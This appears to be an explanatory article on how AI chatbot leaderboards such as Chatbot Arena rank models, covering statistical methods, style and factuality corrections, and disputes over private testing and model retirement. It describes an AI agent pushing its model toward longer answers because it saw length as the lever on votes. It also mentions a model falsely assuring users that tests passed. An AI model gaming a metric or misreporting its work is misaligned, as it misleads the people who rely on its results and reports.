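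Removing a model also removes votes, so the researchers deleted the same number of battles at random for comparison. The lost votes explained some of the changes but not all. For 38% of the models, adding or removing a single other model could improve their rank more than the random deletions did. Real votes are also spread unevenly over pairs, so the Borda count is not the only cause of these shifts. Arena's inverse weights bring the fit closer to the theorem's assumption that all pairs count equally, except where two models never met.

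### Scores that do not assume Bradley-Terry

Another approach is to first estimate how often voters prefer each model to every other model, and then choose how to turn those rates into scores. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* does this with a method called DMLRank, which is nonparametric because it doesn't assume a fixed formula, such as Bradley-Terry, for the preferences themselves.

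DMLRank first trains any suitable machine-learning model to predict the preference for each pair on each prompt, including the chance of a tie. It then converts the predictions for each prompt into scores and averages them over all prompts. Finally, it corrects the predictions with actual votes, as PP-Rank does, giving more weight to errors on rarely shown pairs. This correction gives valid confidence intervals even with a complicated prediction model, provided the model's predictions are accurate enough.

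A site has to choose which scores to use, such as the closest Bradley-Terry strengths, the Borda count, or rank centrality, which uses random walkers as the Markov chain method does. These scores can give different results for the same preferences. In the example with 100 voters, Borda puts B first. A common version of rank centrality picks an opponent at random and moves the walker there with probability equal to the share of voters who prefer that opponent. The walker then spends 51% of its time on B, 38% on A and 11% on C.

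The version in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* never lets the walker stay where it is, which changes the winner to A. The walker spends 43% of its time on A, 35% on B and 22% on C. With only two models, that version always gives each half the time, because the walker has to switch at every step however strongly voters prefer one of them. A site that drops Bradley-Terry therefore still has to make assumptions, and a technical detail can matter as much as the choice of method.

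DMLRank also requires every pair of models to have some chance of appearing for every kind of prompt. Arena's list fails this condition because many of its models were never on the site together. The method also requires that, for a given prompt, whether someone votes doesn't depend on which answer they prefer. Visitors who leave because they see no difference between the answers would violate this condition and make ties look rarer than they are.

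### Which alternatives change the top of the table

Dropping ties can change the leader when the top models are close and tie at different rates. Suppose two models both score 60% against the same evenly rated opponents, with ties counted as half wins, but one ties in 35% of its battles and the other in 40%. Dropping the ties puts the second model about 10 rating points ahead. That would be enough to overturn Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon in late November 2026. However, Arena already counts models with overlapping rank spreads as tied, so a swap between those two would not contradict how it reads the table.

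In Ameli and colleagues' fits, modelling ties and correlations in more detail mostly changed the order of the lower-ranked models. If the site keeps the same definition of a score, DMLRank's correction mainly makes the intervals more reliable. Glicko disagreed strongly with Bradley-Terry on the uneven Arena data, but a rank correlation over 57 models does not show how much of that disagreement was at the top.

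A different definition of the best model can have a much larger effect. In the example with 100 voters, choosing the majority's favourite would put A ahead of a model that scores 92 points higher, and more votes would not make the two definitions agree. Something similar could happen at the top of Arena's list if the leading model beats weak opponents by a wide margin but loses narrowly to its closest rivals. The published scores can't rule this out, but the head-to-head results among the top few models would show it.

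## How are length, formatting and other side effects corrected?

An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit raises a model's score for anything that wins it votes, including long answers and neat headings. Arena's main correction is style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the fit and then scores the models as if their answers had matched in both. Arena has since added terms for an answer's position on the screen and for the company behind the earlier part of a conversation, and it offers an optional adjustment for factual mistakes.

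A length correction already existed for AlpacaEval, an automatic test in which a language model compares other models' answers with those of a fixed baseline. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimated how length affected this judge's choices, then predicted its choices if both answers had been the same length. This raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena did not yet correct for length, so the closer match suggests that the AI judge favored long answers even more strongly than visitors did.

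### The four style terms

The Arena team introduced its own correction in August 2024, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). For each battle, the software counts four things in both answers: tokens, headers, lists and pieces of bold text. It then calculates a relative difference for each:

difference = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The software rescales each difference so that one unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the differences vary across battles. If z₁ to z₄ are the rescaled differences, the formula for a battle becomes:

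P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The fit estimates the four style coefficients, γ₁ to γ₄, together with the models' strengths. The table shows the coefficients LMSYS published and what each implies for a matchup between two equally strong models when one answer is a standard deviation higher on that style feature alone.

| Feature | Coefficient | Win rate | Worth in points | Coefficient with length left out |
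|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 56.2% | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 50.8% | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 50.6% | 4 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 50.5% | 3 | 0.056 |

For length, the odds are e^0.249, or 1.28 to 1, a win rate of about 56%. One unit of strength is 173.7 points, so 0.249 units is 43 points.

The last column shows that the coefficients depend on each other. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so when LMSYS left length out of the fit, the list coefficient absorbed part of length's effect and more than tripled. Any unmeasured feature can distort the four coefficients in the same way.

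The fit can separate length from ability because a model does not always write the longer answer. Suppose models A and B meet 2,000 times, and the longer answer is always one standard deviation longer. A wins 900 of the 1,600 battles in which its answer is longer and 175 of the 400 in which its answer is shorter. That is 53.75% of all the battles, so a fit without style control puts A 26 points ahead. But the longer answer won 56.25% of the time whichever model wrote it, so with style control the two models tie. If A had written the longer answer every time, it would be impossible to tell from these votes whether A won because of length or quality, and the effect of length would have to be estimated from battles between other models.

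### Which models moved

LMSYS wanted to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, ranked so high, and why Claude models ranked lower than many users' experience suggested. These were some of the changes in the overall ranking, which at the time let models with overlapping intervals share a rank:

| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
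| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On hard prompts, the correction moved GPT-4o mini from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet joined ChatGPT-4o in first place. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but with both corrections it stayed sixth overall and gained one place on hard prompts.

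Length has by far the largest coefficient, yet correcting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus much further than correcting for length alone. How far a model moves depends on the length and formatting of its responses as well as on the coefficients. A model that writes plain text at ordinary length gains little from a length correction, however large the coefficient.

Style control has been the default view of Arena's ranking since May 2025 (Huang, Wang and colleagues, *RSI Arena*, 2026). In the data released that July, LMArena found the style coefficients fairly stable over time. But they were not the same for every kind of task. On 26 August 2025, Arena reported that style had different effects in its ranking of models with web search, and made the ordinary Bradley-Terry fit the default there while it studied those effects.

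### Decoration or substance

Style control is meant to remove the advantage a model gains from the length and formatting of its answers. But a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and headings can make a complicated answer easier to follow. LMSYS acknowledged this when it introduced the method. The regression attributes some of the improvement from such an explanation to length. The length coefficient is also an average over all battles, so a model loses as many points for 200 words of useful explanation as for 200 words of padding.

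*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, considers both explanations and treats neither the raw nor the adjusted ranking as definitive. It found a correlation of −0.98 between how much a model's rating changed under style control and how heavily the model formatted its answers. Style control deducts points roughly in proportion to a model's average formatting, so the correlation would be close to −1 whether or not the formatting made the answers better.

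The results also depend on which style features are corrected for. In April 2025, Arena tried adding emojis and tone, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify answers from very negative to very positive. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that adding these features lowered Grok 3 and an experimental Llama 4 Maverick and raised Claude 3.7. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggested that some visitors had asked the model to make fun of them. If so, correcting for tone would partly penalise a model for following instructions.

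Scale AI's Showdown leaderboard corrects for length, Markdown and loading time. In the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. With all three corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

Showdown's users also tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. Correcting for loading time alone dropped Claude Opus 4.1 with extended reasoning from second to seventh. Some of that drop may be unfair, since reasoning takes time and Scale AI found that reasoning helped Claude models on difficult prompts. The case for correcting o3's rank is stronger, because OpenAI's API often returned o3's answers without Markdown, which a developer could probably have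 changed with a short instruction. Correcting for Markdown alone raised o3 from ninth to fifth.

An adjusted score therefore estimates how often visitors would prefer a model if both answers had the same length and formatting, while the raw score estimates how often they prefer its answers as written. The raw score is closer to what someone choosing a chatbot for everyday questions will experience, because they will see its lists and headings. The adjusted score is more useful to a programmer who plans to specify the format anyway, although it doesn't measure how well a long-winded model would do if told to be brief.

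A site could settle part of the dispute by showing randomly chosen visitors the same answers with the Markdown removed and checking whether their votes changed. In 2024, LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials of both length and Markdown. Length is harder to test because shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

### A small arena from scratch

RSI Arena shows how much style control can matter when some models write very short answers. Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents the same unfinished language model from NVIDIA and six days to turn it into an assistant. They then opened an arena to see which assistants people preferred. On the arena's third day, they added NVIDIA's own finished version, NVIDIA Instruct, for comparison.

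The arena ran for four days in October 2026, online and at COLM, a conference on language models in San Francisco. Visitors typed their own questions or drew them from a bank, mostly of questions that people had asked chatbots. Analysis, explanations, facts, advice and mathematics were the most common requests. Two anonymous models answered side by side, and visitors had the same four voting options as on Arena. They could ask follow-up questions, and in some battles both models could search the web.

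At first, every pair of models had the same chance of appearing. From the third day, the site paired models with similar ratings more often and reserved a fixed share of battles for NVIDIA Instruct. That share was 20% on the last day.

The researchers counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. If most votes from a browser failed this test, they discarded all of its votes. They also excluded votes by the organisers. Some battles were attention checks in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. Of the 1,685 votes in ordinary battles, 1,291 remained after this filtering: 1,003 decisive votes, 159 ties and 129 votes for "both are bad".

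Only 795 of these entered the ratings, because the researchers left out battles with web search, as Arena does in its text ranking. They used the style control formula above, estimated the coefficients from their own votes, and counted a tie or "both are bad" as half a win for each side. These are the ratings of NVIDIA Instruct and of the best and worst agent-trained models:

| Model | Without style control | With style control | Change |
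|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Instruct | 1,182 | 1,094 | −88 |
| Trained by GPT-6 Astra | 1,161 | 1,095 | −66 |
| Trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 796 | 887 | +91 |

Style control turned NVIDIA's 21-point lead into a tie, but both results are imprecise. Models received about 145 votes each on average, which by the usual rule of thumb gives each rating a margin of error of nearly 60 points. The site had also favoured close pairs, and the researchers do not describe any inverse weighting to correct for this. In simulations by Sargent and colleagues, favouring close pairs without such weighting made the intervals too narrow.

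The preference for longer answers was much clearer. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes overall, ranging from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. It is harder to determine how much of this was due to length itself and how much to lists and bold text. The researchers later ran a second arena, and the coefficients differed considerably between the two. The table shows how many points each feature was worth per standard deviation, with 95% intervals in brackets.

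| Feature | First arena | Second arena | Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 29 (−6 to 64) | 68 (42 to 97) | 43 |
| Lists | 51 (20 to 84) | 39 (11 to 64) | 5 |
| Headers | −1 (−33 to 30) | 20 (−3 to 44) | 4 |
| Bold text | 39 (5 to 77) | −1 (−28 to 28) | 3 |

Lists helped a response about ten times as much in the first arena as on Arena in 2024, so a small site that copied Arena's coefficients would have applied a very different correction from one fitted to its own votes.

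Some of the short answers probably deserved to lose. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave answers of fewer than 150 characters 21% of the time. That is about 25 words at most, which is rarely enough for advice or analysis. The model gained 91 points from style control but still came last.

For the second arena, each agent received its own model's battles, with the votes, and had three more days to improve the model. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and pushed its model towards longer answers. The DeepSeek-trained model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model's deficit against NVIDIA Instruct shrank from 207 points to 35 even with style control. Its general ability had barely changed, since it closed only another 4% of the gap to NVIDIA Instruct on standard benchmarks. Style control is meant to remove the benefit of length alone, so the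 longer answers may have contained more of what people wanted, or the correction may have been too weak for such a large change in length.

Length did not explain every improvement. The model trained by Step 5 Preview gained 98 points on NVIDIA Instruct with answers about as long as before. The Astra-trained model's median answer length fell from 519 tokens to 305, and the model stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct.

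That tie existed only in the adjusted ratings. Without style control, NVIDIA Instruct led the Astra-trained model by 1,134 to 1,041, and in an extra round of direct battles it won 39 times and lost 18. With style control, which estimates how the models would compare if their answers had equal length and formatting, the Astra-trained model led narrowly, by 1,061 to 1,054.

### Votes from ordinary chats

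On 12 May 2026, Arena began counting votes from the 10% of ordinary chats that it converts into battles. It also planned to add the votes it had collected this way since March, and warned that scores might shift slightly.

The prompts in these chats more often involve coding or detailed instructions, so a model that is good at such work gains from the change even if every visitor votes as before. Arena did not describe a correction for this.

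It did correct for two biases in these votes: the advantage of models from the same company as the earlier replies, and a preference for the answer on the left. Arena added a term for each to the fits for text, vision, search and documents. With these terms, the exponent in the formula for A, the model on the left, contains:

s_A − s_B + style terms + δ × D + κ × C

D is 1 if the battle was converted from an ordinary chat and 0 otherwise, so δ measures the left side's advantage in converted battles. C records whether A or B comes from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies. Arena has not published how it codes C or the sizes of δ and κ, but the natural choice for C is 1 if only A matches, −1 if only B does, and 0 otherwise. If visitors chose the left answer in 53% of converted battles between equal models, δ would be 0.12, or about 21 points.

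The left-hand advantage should do little harm to the ranking even without a correction, provided the site places models on the left and right at random, because each model then gets the advantage about half the time. The company advantage does not cancel out this way, because visitors choose which models they chat with. Suppose two companies have equally good models, but visitors start three times as many chats with the first company's. The first company's models will then enter conversations begun with another of its models three times as often, and without the correction their scores would rise because the company was already popular.

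Arena had seen a similar pattern in ordinary battles. When a visitor continues a conversation after voting, the site draws two new models and gives both of them the winning answer as part of the conversation. About 30% of the votes in the July 2025 data came from these later rounds. Arena found that Gemini models won less often in them, but the drop was smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. The results for OpenAI's models were mixed. Counting the later rounds lowered every Gemini model's score and raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

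On Showdown, one of the two models is always the one the user was already talking to. Scale AI therefore includes a term for that model and a constant term, even in its ranking without style control.

### Adjusting for factual mistakes

Style control doesn't measure whether a polished answer is correct. On 14 July 2026, Arena introduced a factuality adjustment that checks the answers themselves. Arena said it worried more about polish hiding mistakes than about voters rewarding style, since good presentation helps people understand an answer. The adjustment is available for the text and search rankings, but readers have to switch it on.

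Arena takes a random sample of battles and splits each answer into individual claims. It keeps only objective, unambiguous claims that a web search can confirm or refute. For example, it would keep "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but not a claim that the president is doing a good job. AI agents then search the web and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these estimates using a set of claims whose accuracy is known, then averages the adjusted estimates for each answer.

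The comparison between the two averages works like a vote, except that the result can be a fraction:

A's result = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A's average − B's average) / τ))

Suppose A's claims are 95% likely to be true on average and B's are 85% likely. If τ were 0.1, A would get 0.73 of a win and B 0.27. Arena set τ so that these results vary as much as human votes do. Some answers contain no checkable claims, and Arena has separate rules for them:

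| Which answers contain checkable claims | Result |
|---|---|
| Both | A fractional win, from the formula above |
| Only one, and its claims are true overall | A tie |
| Only one, and its claims are false overall | A loss for that answer |
| Neither | Not counted for factuality |

A model can thus avoid losing on factuality by making no claims at all. Arena relies on visitors to vote against such answers.

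Arena combines the two kinds of results by fitting one set of strengths to both, weighting the human votes 75% and factuality 25%. It adds a small penalty to keep the strengths from becoming extreme. If models A and B met only each other, and A won 60% of the votes but averaged 40% on factuality, A's predicted win rate would be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, and its lead would shrink from 70 points to 35.

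Arena expects the 25% weight to keep inaccurate models from reaching the top, but that depends on how far those models lead among voters. In the example, A would stay ahead unless its factuality result fell below 20%. But a model with a seven-point lead, such as Gemini 4 Carbon's in late November 2026, wins only about 51% of votes and would fall behind with a factuality result just under 47%. The adjustment can therefore easily reorder the top few models, but a popular model can still rank above a much less popular one that makes far fewer mistakes.

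At launch, Arena had checked more than two million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. About 87% of the claims in text answers and 89% in search answers were true. Models were most accurate on mathematics and least accurate on law and government.

Most of the leading models lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. OpenAI's GPT models and Grok models generally rose or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropped sharply. Newer models were not always more accurate than older ones from the same company. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series from 2025, and before Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate Opus was version 4.5 from November 2025. OpenAI was the only company whose leading models had steadily become more accurate. Across all models, popularity and accuracy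 were only weakly related, so human votes had captured little of the difference in accuracy.

The weight of 25% is a judgment about what readers want, and readers can't change it. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the company's fact-checking very pedantic and warns against ranking by factuality alone. The method averages over claims, so an answer with one true claim scores higher than an answer with nine true claims and one minor error, even if those nine are what the visitor needed. The check also misses statements that no website can confirm, such as a model's assurance that it ran all the tests and they passed.

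## How do the rules for testing and retiring models affect the ranking?

Arena's rules for testing and retiring models determine which models and scores reach the leaderboard. A developer can test several unreleased versions of a model and publish the score of only one. Arena can also retire a model, after which it no longer shows the model in battles but still uses its old votes to calculate scores.

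*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the most detailed study of these rules. Singh, Nan and colleagues released it at the end of April 2025 and later presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It draws on 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the researchers came from the AI company Cohere and from Stanford, MIT and other universities. Cohere's models compete on the site, and The Logic noted that Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst had previously criticised the test as a poor guide for business customers. The researchers also had evidence that outsiders lacked, because Cohere could enter its own models and see the prompts they received.

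The company behind the site, then called LMArena, replied point by point in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, accepting some of the criticism and disputing much of the rest.

### How many versions companies tested in private

LMArena removed battles with unreleased models from the data it published, so most of the 2 million battles cannot be used to study private testing. To study it, Singh and colleagues ran a program that visited the site from January to March 2025 and started about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in total. In each battle, the program asked the two anonymous models who they were, voted for a tie, and recorded the codenames that appeared. LMArena discards votes on such prompts, so the program did not affect the ranking.

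The researchers attributed 27 unreleased models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. The startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. In a smaller search of the vision ranking, they found another 16 from Meta, bringing its total to 43.

These numbers depend on the models' answers about their own origin, which can be wrong. Several of LMArena's experimental systems, which pass each prompt on to another company's model, answered that they were ChatGPT. The researchers used the systems' codenames to correct those attributions. A Llama model that another company had modified might also name Meta as its developer, because Meta publishes the weights. The researchers attributed seven of Meta's 27 models based on only one to four answers each. The numbers could also be too low, because the program collected only a small sample of battles and the researchers could not attribute another 14 private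 models to anyone.

In its reply, LMArena objected to the claims that the testing was secret and that large companies received special treatment, but it did not contest the count. Its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and any developer could submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. LMArena added that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. It gave no such comparison with Meta or Google, which had the most private models in the study.

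LMArena also promised that a future policy would explicitly allow developers to test multiple versions, a partial concession, since the existing policy evidently had not made this clear. Even a rule open to everyone most helps the companies that know about it and have many versions to test.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model, and each copy's score is equally likely to be 6 points too high or 6 points too low. The better score is 6 points too high unless both are too low, which happens one time in four. A developer who publishes the better score therefore gains (3 × 6 − 1 × 6) / 4 = 3 points on average from chance alone.

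An error of 6 points is realistic, because the standard error after 3,000 votes is about 6.3 points. The next table uses that figure and assumes that chance errors follow a normal curve. It also covers the case where the versions differ in quality and their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

| Versions tested | Identical versions: gain from luck | Different versions: total gain | Part of that total due to luck |
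|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 32 | 3 |
| 27 | 13 | 42 | 4 |
| 50 | 14 | 47 | 4 |

When the versions differ, the total gain is larger but luck contributes less to it, because the version with the highest score is usually one of the best.

Much of the dispute comes from treating these two kinds of gain as one. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, the true scores of a company's versions followed a normal distribution centered on 1200 points, and the company published the version with the highest score. The main text of the study reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, while an appendix reports 50 points from testing 20. Both gains came from real differences in quality, because the simulation as described has no votes and so no chance variation in them. The size of the gain depends on how much the researchers let the versions differ. A gain of 100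 points from ten versions requires true scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is a wide spread for versions of one model.

LMArena raised the same objection in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, and argued that helping developers find their best version is one purpose of a benchmark. In its simulation, which started from real votes, publishing the best of 50 identical versions raised the score by about 11 points after 3,000 votes. This is close to the 14 points in the table, and counting ties as half wins would account for most of the difference. Eleven points is far less than 100 but still enough to change the order of closely ranked models.

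LMArena's objection does not address the complaint about fairness. In another simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company that tested many versions could outrank a rival that had better models on average but was allowed only one attempt. If the company releases the version that earned the score, someone choosing a model has little reason to mind, because that version is good at winning votes. But the ranking is a poor guide to which company builds better models on average. Repeated testing also lets a company select for the tastes of Arena's visitors, which may not match what the company's other users need.

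### Two identical models on the live site

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that can read images, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

LMArena pointed out that the study had left out the confidence intervals. For the identical copies, these were about ±27 and ±20 points, so they overlapped. With intervals that wide, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a third of the time, so the gap was ordinary noise, as LMArena argued. But a developer who publishes only the higher of two scores benefits from this noise.

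The wide intervals also suggest that each copy had only about 600 to 1,200 votes. LMArena assumed 3,000 votes for its estimate of 11 points, and luck affects scores more when there are fewer votes. After 1,000 votes, the highest-scoring of 27 identical versions would be rated about 22 points too high on average.

LMArena argued more convincingly that votes cast after a model's release dilute the lucky excess in its score, since only the earlier votes contain it. If a score is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes, the excess falls to about 6 points after another 3,000 and to about 1 point after another 27,000. The advantage therefore matters most in the first days after release, when the developer announces the model and the press reports its rank.

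To deal with this period, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had 2,000 new votes. Before this promise, LMArena had announced scores after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. If a model already had 2,000 votes at release, half of the points it had gained by luck would remain when it lost the label. For the best of 27 identical versions, that would be about 8 points.

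### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of selective publication involved two models with almost the same name. In its announcement of Llama 4 in early April 2025, which the blogger Willison reproduced, Meta praised Llama 4 Maverick's performance for its cost and cited "an experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on LMArena. That version ranked second. The Maverick that people could download was a different version.

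In an 8 April response quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. It added that Meta's interpretation of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers." LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review and added the downloadable version to the site. That version ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

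A drop of thirty places is unlikely to be due to chance. A more likely explanation is that the experimental version's cheerful manner had helped it win votes, since its score fell when LMArena tried correcting for emojis and tone that month. Many developers train models to please users, and entering such a model is not improper. The problem was that readers of Meta's announcement could easily credit the downloadable model with the experimental version's score.

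The lower rank also calls for some caution. The Decoder noted that the differences between models were often marginal, and that even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* includes an index of benchmark results on which the downloadable version ranked 15th of 101 models at its release. The two lists include different models, so the positions are not directly comparable, but the downloadable version is not near second place on either.

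### Unequal exposure

Singh and colleagues also used their 5,864 battles to estimate how often the site showed each model. For each developer, they reported the highest share of battles that any one of its models reached on a single day. The peak was 34% for both OpenAI and Google, 22% for xAI and 18% for Meta, but only 3.3% for Reka.

These figures come from small samples. OpenAI's is based on 34 appearances by GPT-4.5 in 100 battles, which gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and Reka's on 5 appearances in 151 battles. The method also has the same flaw that the study found in private testing, because the highest of many noisy rates is too high on average. Google had about 25 models in the sample and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances of an unusually high day. Still, a tenfold difference is too large to be due mainly to chance.

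LMArena did not dispute the rates and said it shows the best models more often. New models also got extra battles, and GPT-4.5 reached 34% one day after its release. The study did not compare models of similar age and strength, so it is unclear whether the site favoured large companies beyond the advantage of having many new and highly ranked models.

More battles bring a developer more data and more precise scores. A developer that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt the site sends to that model. Other developers could ask LMArena for 20% of the data on their models. The study estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8%, while leading academic and non-profit labs had less than 1%.

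Private testing increases a developer's share of prompts because each additional version receives its own prompts. When Cohere went from one version to three for the study, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

LMArena accused the study of undercounting open models, contrasting a figure of 8.8% for open-source models with its own figure of 40.9%. The gap came mostly from different definitions. Singh and colleagues counted a model as open source only if its licence met a strict standard. They put models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public but whose licences carry restrictions, in a separate group. Adding the study's two groups together gives 38.5%, close to LMArena's figure.

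### What training on Arena data achieved

Singh and colleagues tested whether this data gives developers an advantage by training three versions of a small Cohere model. Each version had the same amount of training, but the share of training examples that came from Arena battles was 0%, 30% or 70%. The rest were Cohere's own examples, which covered instructions, languages, mathematics and code.

The researchers tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They also tested the versions on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam.

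| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The study describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena correctly replied that this figure does not apply to Chatbot Arena, because ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Chatbot Arena's for existing models in general, but this does not guarantee that a model trained specifically for such prompts would gain as much among Chatbot Arena's voters.

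The experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve a small model's results on prompts from the same source. The flat MMLU scores suggest that the training did not make the model more knowledgeable. But the researchers did not train another version on equally good conversations from elsewhere, so some of the gain may come from general practice at answering open-ended questions. Such practice would also help ordinary users, so it would be odd to call that part of the gain overfitting.

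Repeated prompts somewhat strengthen the researchers' case. In a sample of 197,217 conversations with Cohere's models on the site, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% if close paraphrases are included. A company that has last month's prompts therefore already knows some of this month's, though LMArena's deduplication limits how much the most common prompts count.

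Neither side measured how many points a model gains among real visitors from training on Arena data, the effect that matters most for the ranking. A developer could measure it by entering two versions of a model that differ only in whether they were trained on that data and waiting for a few thousand votes on each.

### How many models disappeared

LMArena's public code listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that many more had almost vanished from the site. Between 3 March and 23 April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models took part in an average of ten battles or fewer. They call all 205 "silently deprecated", which overstates the number retired without notice, because at least nine of them must also have been among the 47 listed. If all 47 were among the 205, the site had almost stopped showing 158 models without an announcement.

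Open models were somewhat more likely to be retired than proprietary ones. The study counts 89% of open-source models, 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary models as retired. High rates are unsurprising on a site that keeps adding better models.

LMArena's policy at the time allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if there were two newer models in the same series "and/or" if more than three developers offered a better model at the same price or less. The critics complained that nobody could check this rule, because prices change and "and/or" leaves it unclear whether one condition is enough. LMArena conceded the main point and promised to explain retirement more clearly and mark retired models.

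### How a retired model can distort the scores

Retiring models can harm the ranking mainly because the kinds of questions visitors ask change over time. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and a model retired in 2023 has no results on the newer mix.

This can change the order of the models that remain. Suppose visitors mostly ask about programming in the first month and about writing in the second. Each pair of models meets 100 times a month, and only the results between B and C depend on the subject:

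| Pair | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50–50 | 50–50 |
| A against C | 60–40 | 60–40 |
| B against C | 90–10 | 20–80 |

If all three models stay for both months, A wins 220 of its 400 battles and B wins 210, so A leads B by 12 points. If the site instead retires C after the first month, B keeps its 90 wins against C from the programming month and never faces C on writing. B then has 190 wins from 300 battles and A has 160, against the same opponents. B leads A by 44 points, although no result between A and B has changed. C finishes last, even though it would have come first on the writing prompts alone.

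Arena's inverse weighting makes this worse because it gives all three pairs equal weight, including the two with votes only from the first month. B's lead grows to 77 points as a result. The weights make up for the small number of votes on retired models, but they also increase the influence of results that may be out of date.

Singh and colleagues ran a similar simulation with four models and two kinds of tasks. Retiring one model halfway through produced a completely different ranking. They chose win rates that changed drastically between the tasks, as in the example above, and did not estimate how far retirement had moved any model on the real leaderboard. LMArena's reply did not address the simulation, so the size of the effect is still unknown.

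The study also warns that retiring models could split the list into groups with no matches between them. A Bradley-Terry fit gives every model a definite score only if, however you divide the models into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. In a simulation with seven models where very few pairs were compared, the fit put four models in the wrong order.

The real list is unlikely to split in this way. A new model is always paired with some models already on the site, whose older battles connect it to retired models. These battles stay in the fit even when the leaderboard no longer displays one of the two models. Arena made this visible in August 2025, when it started including such battles in its published vote totals. Errors in comparing models through long chains of opponents are a more realistic concern.

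### The rules in 2026

Arena's current policy accepts a model for the leaderboard if its weights are public or if people worldwide can use it through a public service or an API. Arena lists the model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, and usually more. If the model doesn't stay available for at least 30 days after its launch, Arena removes it. This prevents a company from offering a model just long enough to earn a score.

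A company can also have a model listed shortly before its release, under conditions that seem designed to prevent another Maverick case. It must announce publicly that the model will be available within two weeks, and confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena takes the model off the list until it has tested the released version. Once Arena starts testing a model that is already public, the developer can't stop the test or keep Arena from publishing the score.

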